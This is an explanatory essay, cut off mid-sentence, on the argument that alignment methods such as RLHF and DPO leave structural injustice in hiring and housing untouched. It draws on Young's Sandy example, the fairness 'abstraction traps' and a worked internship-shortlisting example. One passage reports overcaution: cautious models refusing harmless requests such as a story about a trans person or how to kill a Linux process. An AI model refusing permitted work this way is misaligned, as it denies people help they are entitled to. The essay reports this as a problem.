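# The argument that AI alignment techniques do not address structural injustice

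## What alignment techniques do and what structural injustice means

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) defines AI alignment as the science of making models follow what people, or humanity as a whole, ask for, prefer and value. Structural injustice, a term from political philosophy, is disadvantage that falls on a group because of how rules, markets, resources and everyday habits work together, often without any individual doing anything wrong.

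Some scholars of algorithmic fairness argue that alignment does very little about structural injustice, because it changes what a model says or does, while much discrimination comes from the institutions that use models, the settings they use them in, and the data behind them. Defenders of work on models reply that changing a model's behaviour prevents real discrimination, even if other things also need to change. Others want to extend alignment to companies and public bodies. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what engineers do to a model when they align it and what philosophers mean by "structural".

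### Training a model on human preferences

An alignment technique is any method meant to make a model behave as its developers or users intend, or to check that it does. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Engineers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting "base model" can do little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order, and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, answers in two sentences and stops.

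The standard recipe for training a language model to follow instructions dates from InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The team first hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The three steps of RLHF proper start from the resulting model, which answers questions.

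In the simplest version of output comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. OpenAI sped this up by having raters rank four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. This step used about 33,000 prompts. Raters agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

**Fitting a reward model.** Forty people cannot grade millions of responses, so engineers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. To connect those numbers to the raters' choices, engineers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

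$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred (the winner), $y_l$ is the loser, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88 percent chance.

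Engineers then adjust the reward model until its scores fit the choices that raters really made. They do this by minimising a loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define in a way that comes to this:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model $r_\phi$. For comparison $i$, the gap $\Delta_i$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Before averaging, a pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the loss.

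This formula assumes that a single reward function underlies everyone's choices. If seven raters in ten prefer response A to response B, the best fit gives A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's. The three who preferred B make the gap smaller, but A still has the higher reward.

**Training the language model.** The engineers now go back to the language model and train it to produce responses that score well, without letting it wander too far from where it started:

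$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from a data set $\mathcal{D}$ and over the model's responses to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes $\pi_\theta$ for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

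In practice, engineers apply that penalty to each response separately. If the new model is ten times more likely than the old one to give an answer, they subtract about $2.3\beta$ from that answer's reward, since the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then generates answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The penalty exists because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgment and is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. Without some restraint, training can produce odd responses that score highly but that no person would like. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. As a side effect, a larger $\beta$ preserves more of the original model's behaviour.

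The recipe worked very well by its own measure, the preferences of human raters. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values."

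They also had trouble measuring harm. At first they asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but answering took too much guesswork about how someone would eventually use the text. So they replaced the question with narrower ones about the text itself, such as whether it denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

### Skipping the reward model, and replacing the raters

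RLHF is awkward to run, since it means training several networks and generating text all through the process. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of most of that. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the training objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward in terms of the model: it equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, which leaves a loss that engineers can apply to the language model directly:

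$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i = s_\theta(\text{preferred}) - s_\theta(\text{rejected})$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the reward that the language model implies for a response. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began.

DPO makes the preferred response more likely than it was before and the rejected one less likely, pushing hardest on the pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the two methods match only under an assumption that usually goes unstated. Whether or not that assumption holds, both methods use the same human comparisons.

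AI feedback uses a language model instead of people to make the comparisons. Engineers might give the model a text and two summaries, and have it complete the line "Preferred Summary=". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as paying people. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the engineers train on the results. This reduces human labelling, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that the final model is only as good as the principles.

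RLHF and these related methods are together called preference training, which is now only one part of the training that follows the base stage. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training remains the stage that deals with manner, tone, and qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

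### Looking inside a model and testing what it can do

Some alignment techniques examine a model without changing it. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to learn how it represents concepts and arrives at its outputs. A language model contains billions of numbers, and no line of code shows why it gave one answer rather than another. So a researcher might record the activity while the model processes sentences about men and about women, look for a pattern that tracks gender, and then suppress that pattern to see if the answers change. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe interpretability as auditing opaque mechanisms.

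A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually before release, and often focuses on dangerous abilities. For example, testers might give the model a piece of software with a known security hole and count how often it breaks in. A developer can use the result to decide whether the model needs more safeguards, or whether to release it at all.

### Sandy's search for an apartment

Most of this debate relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) begins with the invented but ordinary case of Sandy, a single mother of two.

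A developer has bought Sandy's run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. She doesn't much mind at first, because the rent is too high and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She decides to look for a place closer to work.

An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her. But most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments there are expensive. The suburban apartments she can afford are mostly on the far side of the city. She concludes that she will need a car, and puts some of her rent money towards the payments. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.

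After two months of searching, with eviction close, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. The children will take the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. Then the landlord asks for the usual deposit of three months' rent. She has already spent her savings on the down payment for the car, so she can't take the apartment, and she and her children may end up homeless.

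Nobody in the story breaks a rule. The developer is allowed to buy a building, the car seller to ask for a down payment, and the landlord to ask for a deposit. Sandy works steadily, looks after her children, and makes sensible choices throughout. In the 2003 version she is also white, so racial prejudice among landlords can't explain what happens to her.

Young also argues that Sandy's housing problem was predictable, unlike the bad luck of being struck by lightning. A city that leaves housing to the market, with little large-scale non-profit building, will have too few decent cheap homes. The shortage comes from the ordinary conduct of renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, estate agents, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners.

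### What makes the explanation structural

Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people find already in place when they act. The deposit is a rule, while the roads and rail lines are physical surroundings, with routes that planners fixed long before Sandy went looking. Together, these structures sort people into positions that largely determine their options. The owner of an apartment complex is also constrained, but far less.

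Structures exist only because people, including those they hurt, keep acting on them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because everyone around her considers them safer and more comfortable. As people move there because of this belief, money and good schools follow, city neighbourhoods decline, and the belief becomes more accurate. Suburban rents also rise beyond what Sandy can afford. No one intended that result, and no one can trace her eviction to a particular condominium buyer.

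One way to check whether an explanation is structural is to imagine different people in the same roles. If Sandy had a kinder landlord who waived the deposit, she would have a home. But there would still be more families in her position than decent apartments they could afford, so another family would go without. The landlord's character affects which families lose out but has little effect on how many do. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim write that a structural explanation appeals to widespread habits, norms and material conditions rather than to the acts of particular people, and that it can account for why the same groups keep ending up worse off.

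In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) defines structural injustice as a condition in which many actions within institutions combine to put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same combination of actions must also enable other people to dominate or give them access to abundant resources. Young distinguishes this from a wrong done by an individual and from a deliberately repressive state policy. She then builds a theory of who is responsible for repairing such injustices, given that hardly anyone is to blame in the usual sense.

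Structural injustice can involve serious wrongdoing by individuals, even though Sandy's story has no villains. Young's main example in the 2005 essay is the global clothing industry, where factories pay less than the legal minimum wage, lock exits, and threaten or beat workers who try to organise. She calls the injustice structural because long chains of subcontractors under price pressure keep producing such factories, whoever owns them. The philosopher David Estlund (2020) makes the more general point that structural injustice is not a matter of personal hatred but could still rest on wrongful conduct by individuals.

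Himmelreich and Lim defend the concept of structural injustice, but concede that such an injustice can be as hard to understand as to solve, and that sceptics see loose conjecture with no causal mechanism specified. Young doesn't try to prove that Sandy suffers an injustice. She expects most readers to agree, and assumes it for the rest of the lecture.

### One job application

Hiring illustrates the difference between structural injustice and more familiar kinds of unfairness. Himmelreich and Lim imagine two applicants, Lakisha, who is Black, and Emily, who is white. Emily gets the job, which raises the question of why Lakisha didn't.

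If a manager throws away a woman's job application because she is Black, that is an individual wrong. The manager is to blame, and a fairer manager would have given her an interview.

Or perhaps the manager is fair-minded but relies on a scoring formula that the company fitted to its past hiring decisions. The formula takes off points for first names that are common among Black applicants. This is a biased decision rule. Replacing the manager would not fix it, but someone can detect it with a name-swap test, by submitting the same form once as Lakisha and once as Emily and comparing the scores. Correcting the formula would then remove this particular bias.

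Now suppose the formula ignores names. It gives points for two years of similar work, for a car (the shift starts at six in the morning), and for a recommendation from a current employee. All three help predict who will do well. Lakisha has none of them. Her school had little money, the firms that offer a first job are in suburbs with hardly any buses, and the current employees, who are mostly white, recommend people they know. The formula passes a name-swap test, because the company would also turn down an Emily with Lakisha's record. Lawyers would say that the rule has a disparate impact, meaning that it treats everyone alike on its face but disadvantages one group. The structural injustice is the pattern that such rules produce across many employers and over years. Other employers nearby use similar rules for similar reasons, so Lakisha's next application will probably fail too, and each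 failure leaves her with less experience to show.

*State-mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes Toni, a woman in much the same position. She goes from one insecure agency job to the next and faces homelessness, though no employer has broken the law.

Real cases are messier than these. The prejudiced manager didn't invent his stereotypes, and the faulty formula copied earlier managers' decisions, so social structure contributed to both cases. The company in the last version also has some control over the outcome, since it could stop giving points for recommendations at any time. And it can be hard for an outsider to tell which kind of case is which. Fairness means treating like cases alike, as Himmelreich and Lim observe, but in an unjust society it is hard to know which differences between Lakisha and Emily would exist in a just one.

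### Two research communities

Most people who study these problems are either AI safety researchers or AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers work on control, robustness and catastrophic risk, and they or the companies that employ them developed most of the techniques described above. Ethics researchers, many of whom study algorithmic fairness, work on discrimination and accountability in systems already in use. When something goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology and the people and institutions that build it, run it or are affected by it.

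The groups don't mix much. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and found about 2,900 on each side and 609 in between. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one group. Individual researchers seem less divided, because about half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both groups' lists.

The word "alignment" causes confusion because it has several meanings, which *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes. In one sense, a model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, which is roughly the aim of RLHF. A second sense applies to deployed systems in realistic settings, where a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A third, common among safety researchers, is about preventing future AI systems from pursuing goals of their own against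 human interests. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wanted is aligned in the first sense, but it is misaligned in the second if it also polarises its users.

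## The argument that discrimination arises outside the model

Structural critics can accept that RLHF does what engineers say it does and still doubt that it helps someone like Lakisha. They object to where it acts. At full strength, their argument has five premises:

1. Discrimination does its damage through outcomes: who gets the job, the apartment or the hospital appointment. A model's output is only one step on the way to an outcome.
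2. Much of the disadvantage comes from the other steps. Institutions choose rules and targets, past injustice shapes people's records and qualifications, and staff decide what to do with a model's output.
3. Alignment techniques change or check how a model behaves. They leave the rules, the distribution of resources and the conduct of staff as they were.
4. Correcting one step doesn't remove the disadvantage that the other steps produce, unless the correction leads someone to change those steps too.
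5. Alignment gives nobody a reason to change them.

Therefore, alignment leaves much of the discrimination in place.

This is the moderate version of the argument, which holds that alignment is insufficient. The strong version, which holds that alignment is merely cosmetic, requires the further premise that either the model's own behaviour adds almost nothing to the harm or institutions will find another way to produce whatever disadvantage engineers remove.

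That extra premise is hard to defend in general. If a company lets a model reject applicants without human review, removing a bias against Black applicants' names gets some of those applicants interviews. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) concludes that social and technical components are equally involved in discriminating and in assuring fairness, which would leave a lot for engineers to do. But good examples also support the second premise. Himmelreich and Lim describe a hospital algorithm that correctly predicted patients' costs but underestimated Black patients' needs, because the health system spent less on them.

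Most critics who write about alignment defend something close to the moderate version. An article in The Conversation grants that alignment research may be useful, but objects that treating safety as a technical problem leaves technologists to decide which risks and values count. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. The version published in 2025 changed "woefully" to "deeply" and added that RLHF may be counterproductive if people treat it as a silver bullet.

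### Five traps in the work on fair algorithms

Critics first applied the argument to fairness-aware machine learning, a branch of computer science whose researchers write definitions of fairness as equations and build models that satisfy them. One common definition requires a model to give positive decisions to the same share of each group.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that this approach makes a category error by treating fairness as a property of software rather than of the court system or job market that uses it. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice known as abstraction. Selbst and colleagues named five "abstraction traps" that result from this practice.

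The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Courts in the United States use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing if released before trial. A vendor may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike, within some margin. But judges make the decisions, and they don't follow the scores consistently. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants. Judges overrule three in ten of the recommendations to release Black defendants and one in ten of the recommendations to release white defendants, and they release nobody else. They therefore release 42 percent of Black defendants and 54 percent of white defendants, even though the software still meets the vendor's guarantee.

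Programmers like to reuse code, and predicting who will default on a loan looks to them much like predicting who will be a bad employee. The portability trap is to assume that fairness carries over with the code. Some methods assume that recorded data are close to the facts, while others assume that groups are alike in the respects that matter, and either assumption can be reasonable in one place and wrong in another. Even two court districts may differ too much to share a tool. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

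The formalism trap is the mistake of treating an equation as the full meaning of fairness. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the error rates of the COMPAS risk score differed between groups, and its developer replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can't settle which definition to use, because that depends partly on how much harm an error does. An employer who interviews a weak candidate loses a little time, while a court that wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous may keep that person locked up. Whether a decision is legal can also depend on the reason for it. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but could lawfully fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is identical. People also continue to disagree about what fairness requires, but a programmer has to choose one definition to write into the code.

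New tools also change the behaviour of the people who use them, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion into the court's work. Over time, scores may also change how judges weigh the recognised purposes of punishment. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven, including rehabilitation, deterrence and keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who get a number only for dangerousness may come to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

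People fall into the solutionism trap when they overlook the possibility that the best remedy involves no new technology. An engineer who starts with a model and keeps improving it never asks whether anyone should build it. For instance, if defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, help with transport might do more good than a better prediction. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares work in the humanities with software engineering, reports that some humanities scholars go further and call for "ethical refusal", a willingness to question whether certain technologies should exist.

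Selbst and colleagues still see a role for engineers. They describe most individual papers in the field as excellent on their own terms, and they recommend including at least one social element in any analysis of fairness, such as the judge who reads the score. But they worry about what sociologists call rhetorical closure, in which people declare a problem solved and move on. A court that has bought a "fair" score may stop looking for other causes of unequal detention. If that happens often, a technical fix could do harm even when it works as advertised. They base this worry on the history of other technologies and don't measure how often it happens with risk scores.

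### Kasirzadeh's objection and a reply

In 2022 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connected the criticism of fairness metrics to Iris Marion Young's work. Feminist political philosophers had long objected to treating justice as only a question of who gets how much, and Kasirzadeh thought that work on algorithmic fairness had inherited this narrow view. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, quote her conclusion that the field "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope". She objects that it reduces fairness to a single metric and leaves out power and social dynamics. In Sandy's search for an apartment, for example, comparing her with a landlord's other applicants could show that he treated them all alike.

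Hertweck and colleagues offer a different account of what the metrics are for. A theory of justice states what each person ought to receive, and real decision systems always miss that ideal for somebody. A fairness metric tests whether the misses fall more heavily on one group. For a theory that calls for equality, the test is whether

$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid a) = \mathbb{E}(U \mid b)$$

Here $U$ is the benefit a person gets from a decision, and the two sides are its average in groups $a$ and $b$.

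They illustrate the test with an exam. Every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority group. Grades hardly vary across the class, so the marking looks nearly just, and only a comparison of the group averages exposes the bias. They also imagine a bank clerk who tosses a coin to decide each loan. The group averages are about equal, although the clerk denies loans to half of the people who could have repaid them. So a good result on the metric doesn't show that a system is just.

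The right way to compare groups depends on the theory of justice. Suppose justice requires that everyone has enough medicine, and half a pill cures nobody. Then the test should compare the share of each group that gets a whole pill, not the average number of pills per group.

This is a useful defence of metrics but not really a rebuttal of Kasirzadeh. Hertweck and colleagues write that they "strongly agree" with her, and they use "structural injustice" only for what an analyst can evaluate from a decision system's own data. In Young's sense, the exam isn't a structural case, since one prejudiced teacher causes the whole gap and replacing that teacher would close it. The metric reveals the gap but doesn't show whether a bad teacher or a bad housing market caused it. Using it also requires deciding which people are equally deserving, and past injustice may already have affected who can repay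 a loan.

Structural causes can be measured even when they lie outside a model, and Kasirzadeh has since worked on measuring them. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, defines a social determinant as a condition of a place or institution that many people share and that social forces largely shape. School funding per pupil in a postal district is one. An applicant's race is not, because it belongs to the individual. The postal code itself doesn't count either, because it is only a label and not something a government could improve, as it could school funding. Researchers often lack the data to study social determinants, because many standard data sets for testing fair algorithms leave out addresses.

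### How the argument reached alignment

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the five traps to AI safety research. It found that safety researchers consider ripple effects to some extent, but in a narrowly formal way.

Accidents provided more concrete evidence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a workshop paper that other scholars had earlier cited as a 2020 work, Raji and Dobbe compared real failures with the categories in an influential 2016 list of safety problems. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wrote the list, defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced harmful, unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the technical design had gone wrong.

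In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a backup for inattentive operators, which is what a safety researcher might design after classifying the crash as "absent supervision". Managers could review the operators' behaviour after each trip, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

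In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the car's system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much, and investigators faulted how the car checked that its driver was paying attention.

A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. Doctors then revised the lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug, based on a trial that included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

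None of these cases is about discrimination, and the software failed in both crashes. If the car had recognised the pedestrian, it probably would not have killed her. So the cases support the moderate version of the argument better than the strong one. They show that an institution can neglect a working safety feature, and that improving the feature would not fix the neglect.

Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that designers mean well and do not foresee harm. A company may know that its product hurts people and accept it, because those people have little influence over the company. They mention the badly paid workers who label disturbing material for training data, and the addictive design of some platforms. Dobbe returned to the narrowness of safety research in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

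Kalluri made the point about power most directly in a 2020 essay in *Nature*. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues summarise the essay as arguing that asking whether an AI system is "safe" or "fair" misses the point, and that the important question is how AI shifts power. This differs from the complaint that alignment leaves discrimination in place, because it would apply even to an unbiased model. Landlords using a tenant-screening model that made no mistakes and treated every group alike would still learn a great deal about applicants, who would learn nothing about the landlords in return. A test for bias would not detect this advantage, though whether it is unjust depends on what the landlords do with it.

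### Helpful, harmless and honest

Dahlgren Lindström, Dobbe and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument against alignment techniques. They start with three goals that researchers at Anthropic set for AI assistants in 2021. A *helpful* assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, as long as this isn't harmful. A *harmless* one is not offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias". An *honest* one gives accurate information and expresses suitable levels of confidence, so that when it is 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time.

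The researchers who proposed these criteria called them partly subjective, and wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. A later Anthropic team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think this leaves crowdworkers to answer an ethical question without guidance. They cite experiments in which raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

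Critics mainly object that raters compare two pieces of text on a screen, away from any real use, while many documented harms appear only once an organisation is using the model. OpenAI's labelers ran into this problem with InstructGPT, and the narrower questions they answered instead could not cover harms that depend on how a model is used.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that "least harmful" has replaced "harmless". In Constitutional AI, the model that compares two responses must choose the less harmful one, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Both responses may be harmful, and politeness is a poor guide to harm.

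The mathematics of preference training partly supports the objection. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward would change nothing, and no reward marks the point where a response becomes harmless. Still, if one of the two responses is harmless, choosing the less harmful one is enough. The objection is stronger when both responses share the same fault, as when two shortlists differ in tone but are based on the same unfair requirement.

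Harmlessness also conflicts with helpfulness. A model trained to be very cautious may refuse to tell a story about a trans person, or to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Refusing to tell the story can itself do harm by implying that trans people are an improper subject. Engineers can reduce such refusals with further training, but somebody has to decide how to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, and the people affected by the refusals usually have no say.

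As an alternative, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues propose designing institutions and processes along with the technology. Institutional design means arranging the roles and relations of everyone who owns, runs or depends on a system. For a hiring system, that might include a right of appeal and a named manager who must review the system's rejections. Process design covers how people make those arrangements. For example, job applicants might have representatives on the committee that chooses the hiring criteria.

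Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues borrow much of this from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in systems such as aircraft and power plants. One of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson, described a "curse of flexibility", in which software can do so many things that nobody works out what it should do. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues therefore want developers to stop relying on very large general-purpose models and build smaller ones for limited purposes, with requirements that people can state and check. This might well prevent some accidents, but it would do little about a bad requirement, since a small hiring model can apply an unfair rule as reliably as a large one.

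Their argument is conceptual, and they analysed no data, so they can't say how much discrimination remains after RLHF. They see promise in some technical work, including a method that simulates the consequences of a conversation and shows them to raters before asking for a judgment. This would partly answer their objection about context, though a simulation can include only the consequences its designers thought of.

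### What the RLHF objective leaves out

The training objective illustrates the critics' point. When a model is used in hiring, the employer writes the prompt, and the raters, or the engineers who instruct them, decide what counts as a good response. The applicant has no part in either, so her interests affect the reward only if a rater happens to think of her.

The employer's rules appear only as instructions in the prompt. The formula does not represent the recruiter who reads the output, the law on discrimination, or other nearby employers who use similar rules. The reward model scores one response at a time, but the difference between two groups' chances of selection emerges only over many decisions.

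Engineers with data on group membership could add a term to the objective that penalises unequal selection rates, as researchers on fair algorithms have done for years. Someone would then have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable, so the questions in the formalism trap would come up again.

### Two thousand applicants and an internship

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, all equally able to do the job. Half of group A and 30 percent of group B have done an internship. An employer removes all information about group membership and tells a language model to shortlist everyone who has done an internship.

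The model shortlists 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. It passes a name-swap test, yet members of group B are 60% as likely to be shortlisted as members of group A. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) uses the term "proxy discrimination" for discriminatory effects that arise even when an algorithm has no information about race or similar characteristics.

US regulators use 80 percent as a rough threshold for this ratio, so 0.6 would attract their attention. As Selbst and colleagues point out, the threshold is only the first step in a legal test. The employer can reply that the requirement is job-related and a business necessity. The applicants can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. They would have a good case here, because a short work test would show that the groups are equally able.

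Training the model to write kinder rejections, or to avoid stereotypes about group B, would leave the ratio at 0.6. Replacing the internship requirement with the work test would bring it close to 1. More internships for group B would also raise the ratio, to 0.8 if 40 percent of the group had one and to 1 if 50 percent did. The employer can change the requirement quickly, but the supply of internships depends on other firms, universities and perhaps governments.

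The employer might prefer to keep the requirement and adjust the numbers by group. Tang and colleagues argue that this can create new structural injustice. In their model of college admissions, minority applicants live disproportionately in a poor region, and preparation for college depends on region, not race. Internships could follow the same pattern. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of applicants from richer neighbourhoods and 20 percent from poorer ones have had an internship. If three-quarters of group A live in richer neighbourhoods and three-quarters of group B live in poorer ones, then 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have had an internship, as above.

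The table compares three ways to shortlist 800 people. The second takes 400 from each group, choosing those with internships first and filling any remaining places at random. The third takes 400 from each type of neighbourhood in the same way.

| Applicants | Number | Everyone with an internship | 400 from each group | 400 from each type of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, richer | 750 | 60% | 48% | 40% |
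| Group A, poorer | 250 | 20% | 16% | 40% |
| Group B, richer | 250 | 60% | 66% | 40% |
| Group B, poorer | 750 | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| Ratio, B to A | | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Selecting equal numbers from each group evens the ratio, but it leaves poorer members of group A worse off than before. They had as much trouble getting internships as their neighbours in group B, and now have about half their neighbours' chance of being selected. Selecting by neighbourhood avoids this without using group membership. This closes the whole gap only because neighbourhood is its sole cause in this example. If employers also preferred group A when handing out internships, some of the gap would remain.

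So far the model has only followed an instruction, but many employers would give a vaguer one, such as "pick the best 800". If the model then favours internships without being told to, the criterion is part of its behaviour, and the developer could train it to rely on better evidence. This is a problem for the strong version of the argument, because the unfair criterion can come from the model as well as from the employer.

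Even when the employer sets the rule, a language model could at least flag it without data on anyone's group. Its training data include plenty of writing about unpaid internships and who can afford to take them, so it could warn the employer as soon as it received the instruction. Calculating the actual ratio takes only one division, but the model would need the results for the whole pool and a record of each applicant's group, which the employer may hold separately.

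Whether a model gives such warnings depends a good deal on what its developer rewards. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues complain that developers often equate helpfulness with carrying out a request as stated, and overlook that questioning the request can also help. They cite research in which raters and reward models preferred answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. A rater who asked for a shortlist might well mark down a response that opens with a warning about the criteria. But a developer could instruct raters to prefer the warning, and preference training would then encourage it. The recruiter could still ignore the warning, but would have a specific reason to reconsider the internship requirement. The fifth premise, that alignment gives nobody a reason to change the other steps, would therefore no longer hold for that employer.

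## Replies from alignment researchers and proposals to widen alignment

An employer who wants capable staff but favors applicants who have done internships is using a poor proxy for ability. Many alignment researchers would say that they study poor proxies, so the structural critics have described a problem within the field.

### Bad proxies and the people they leave out

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between what people want from a model and the proxy they train it on. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs fits this definition well because it used cost as a proxy for health. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) finds proxies at every stage of development. The task engineers set a model stands in for a real-world problem, and the test data stand in for the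 conditions of use.

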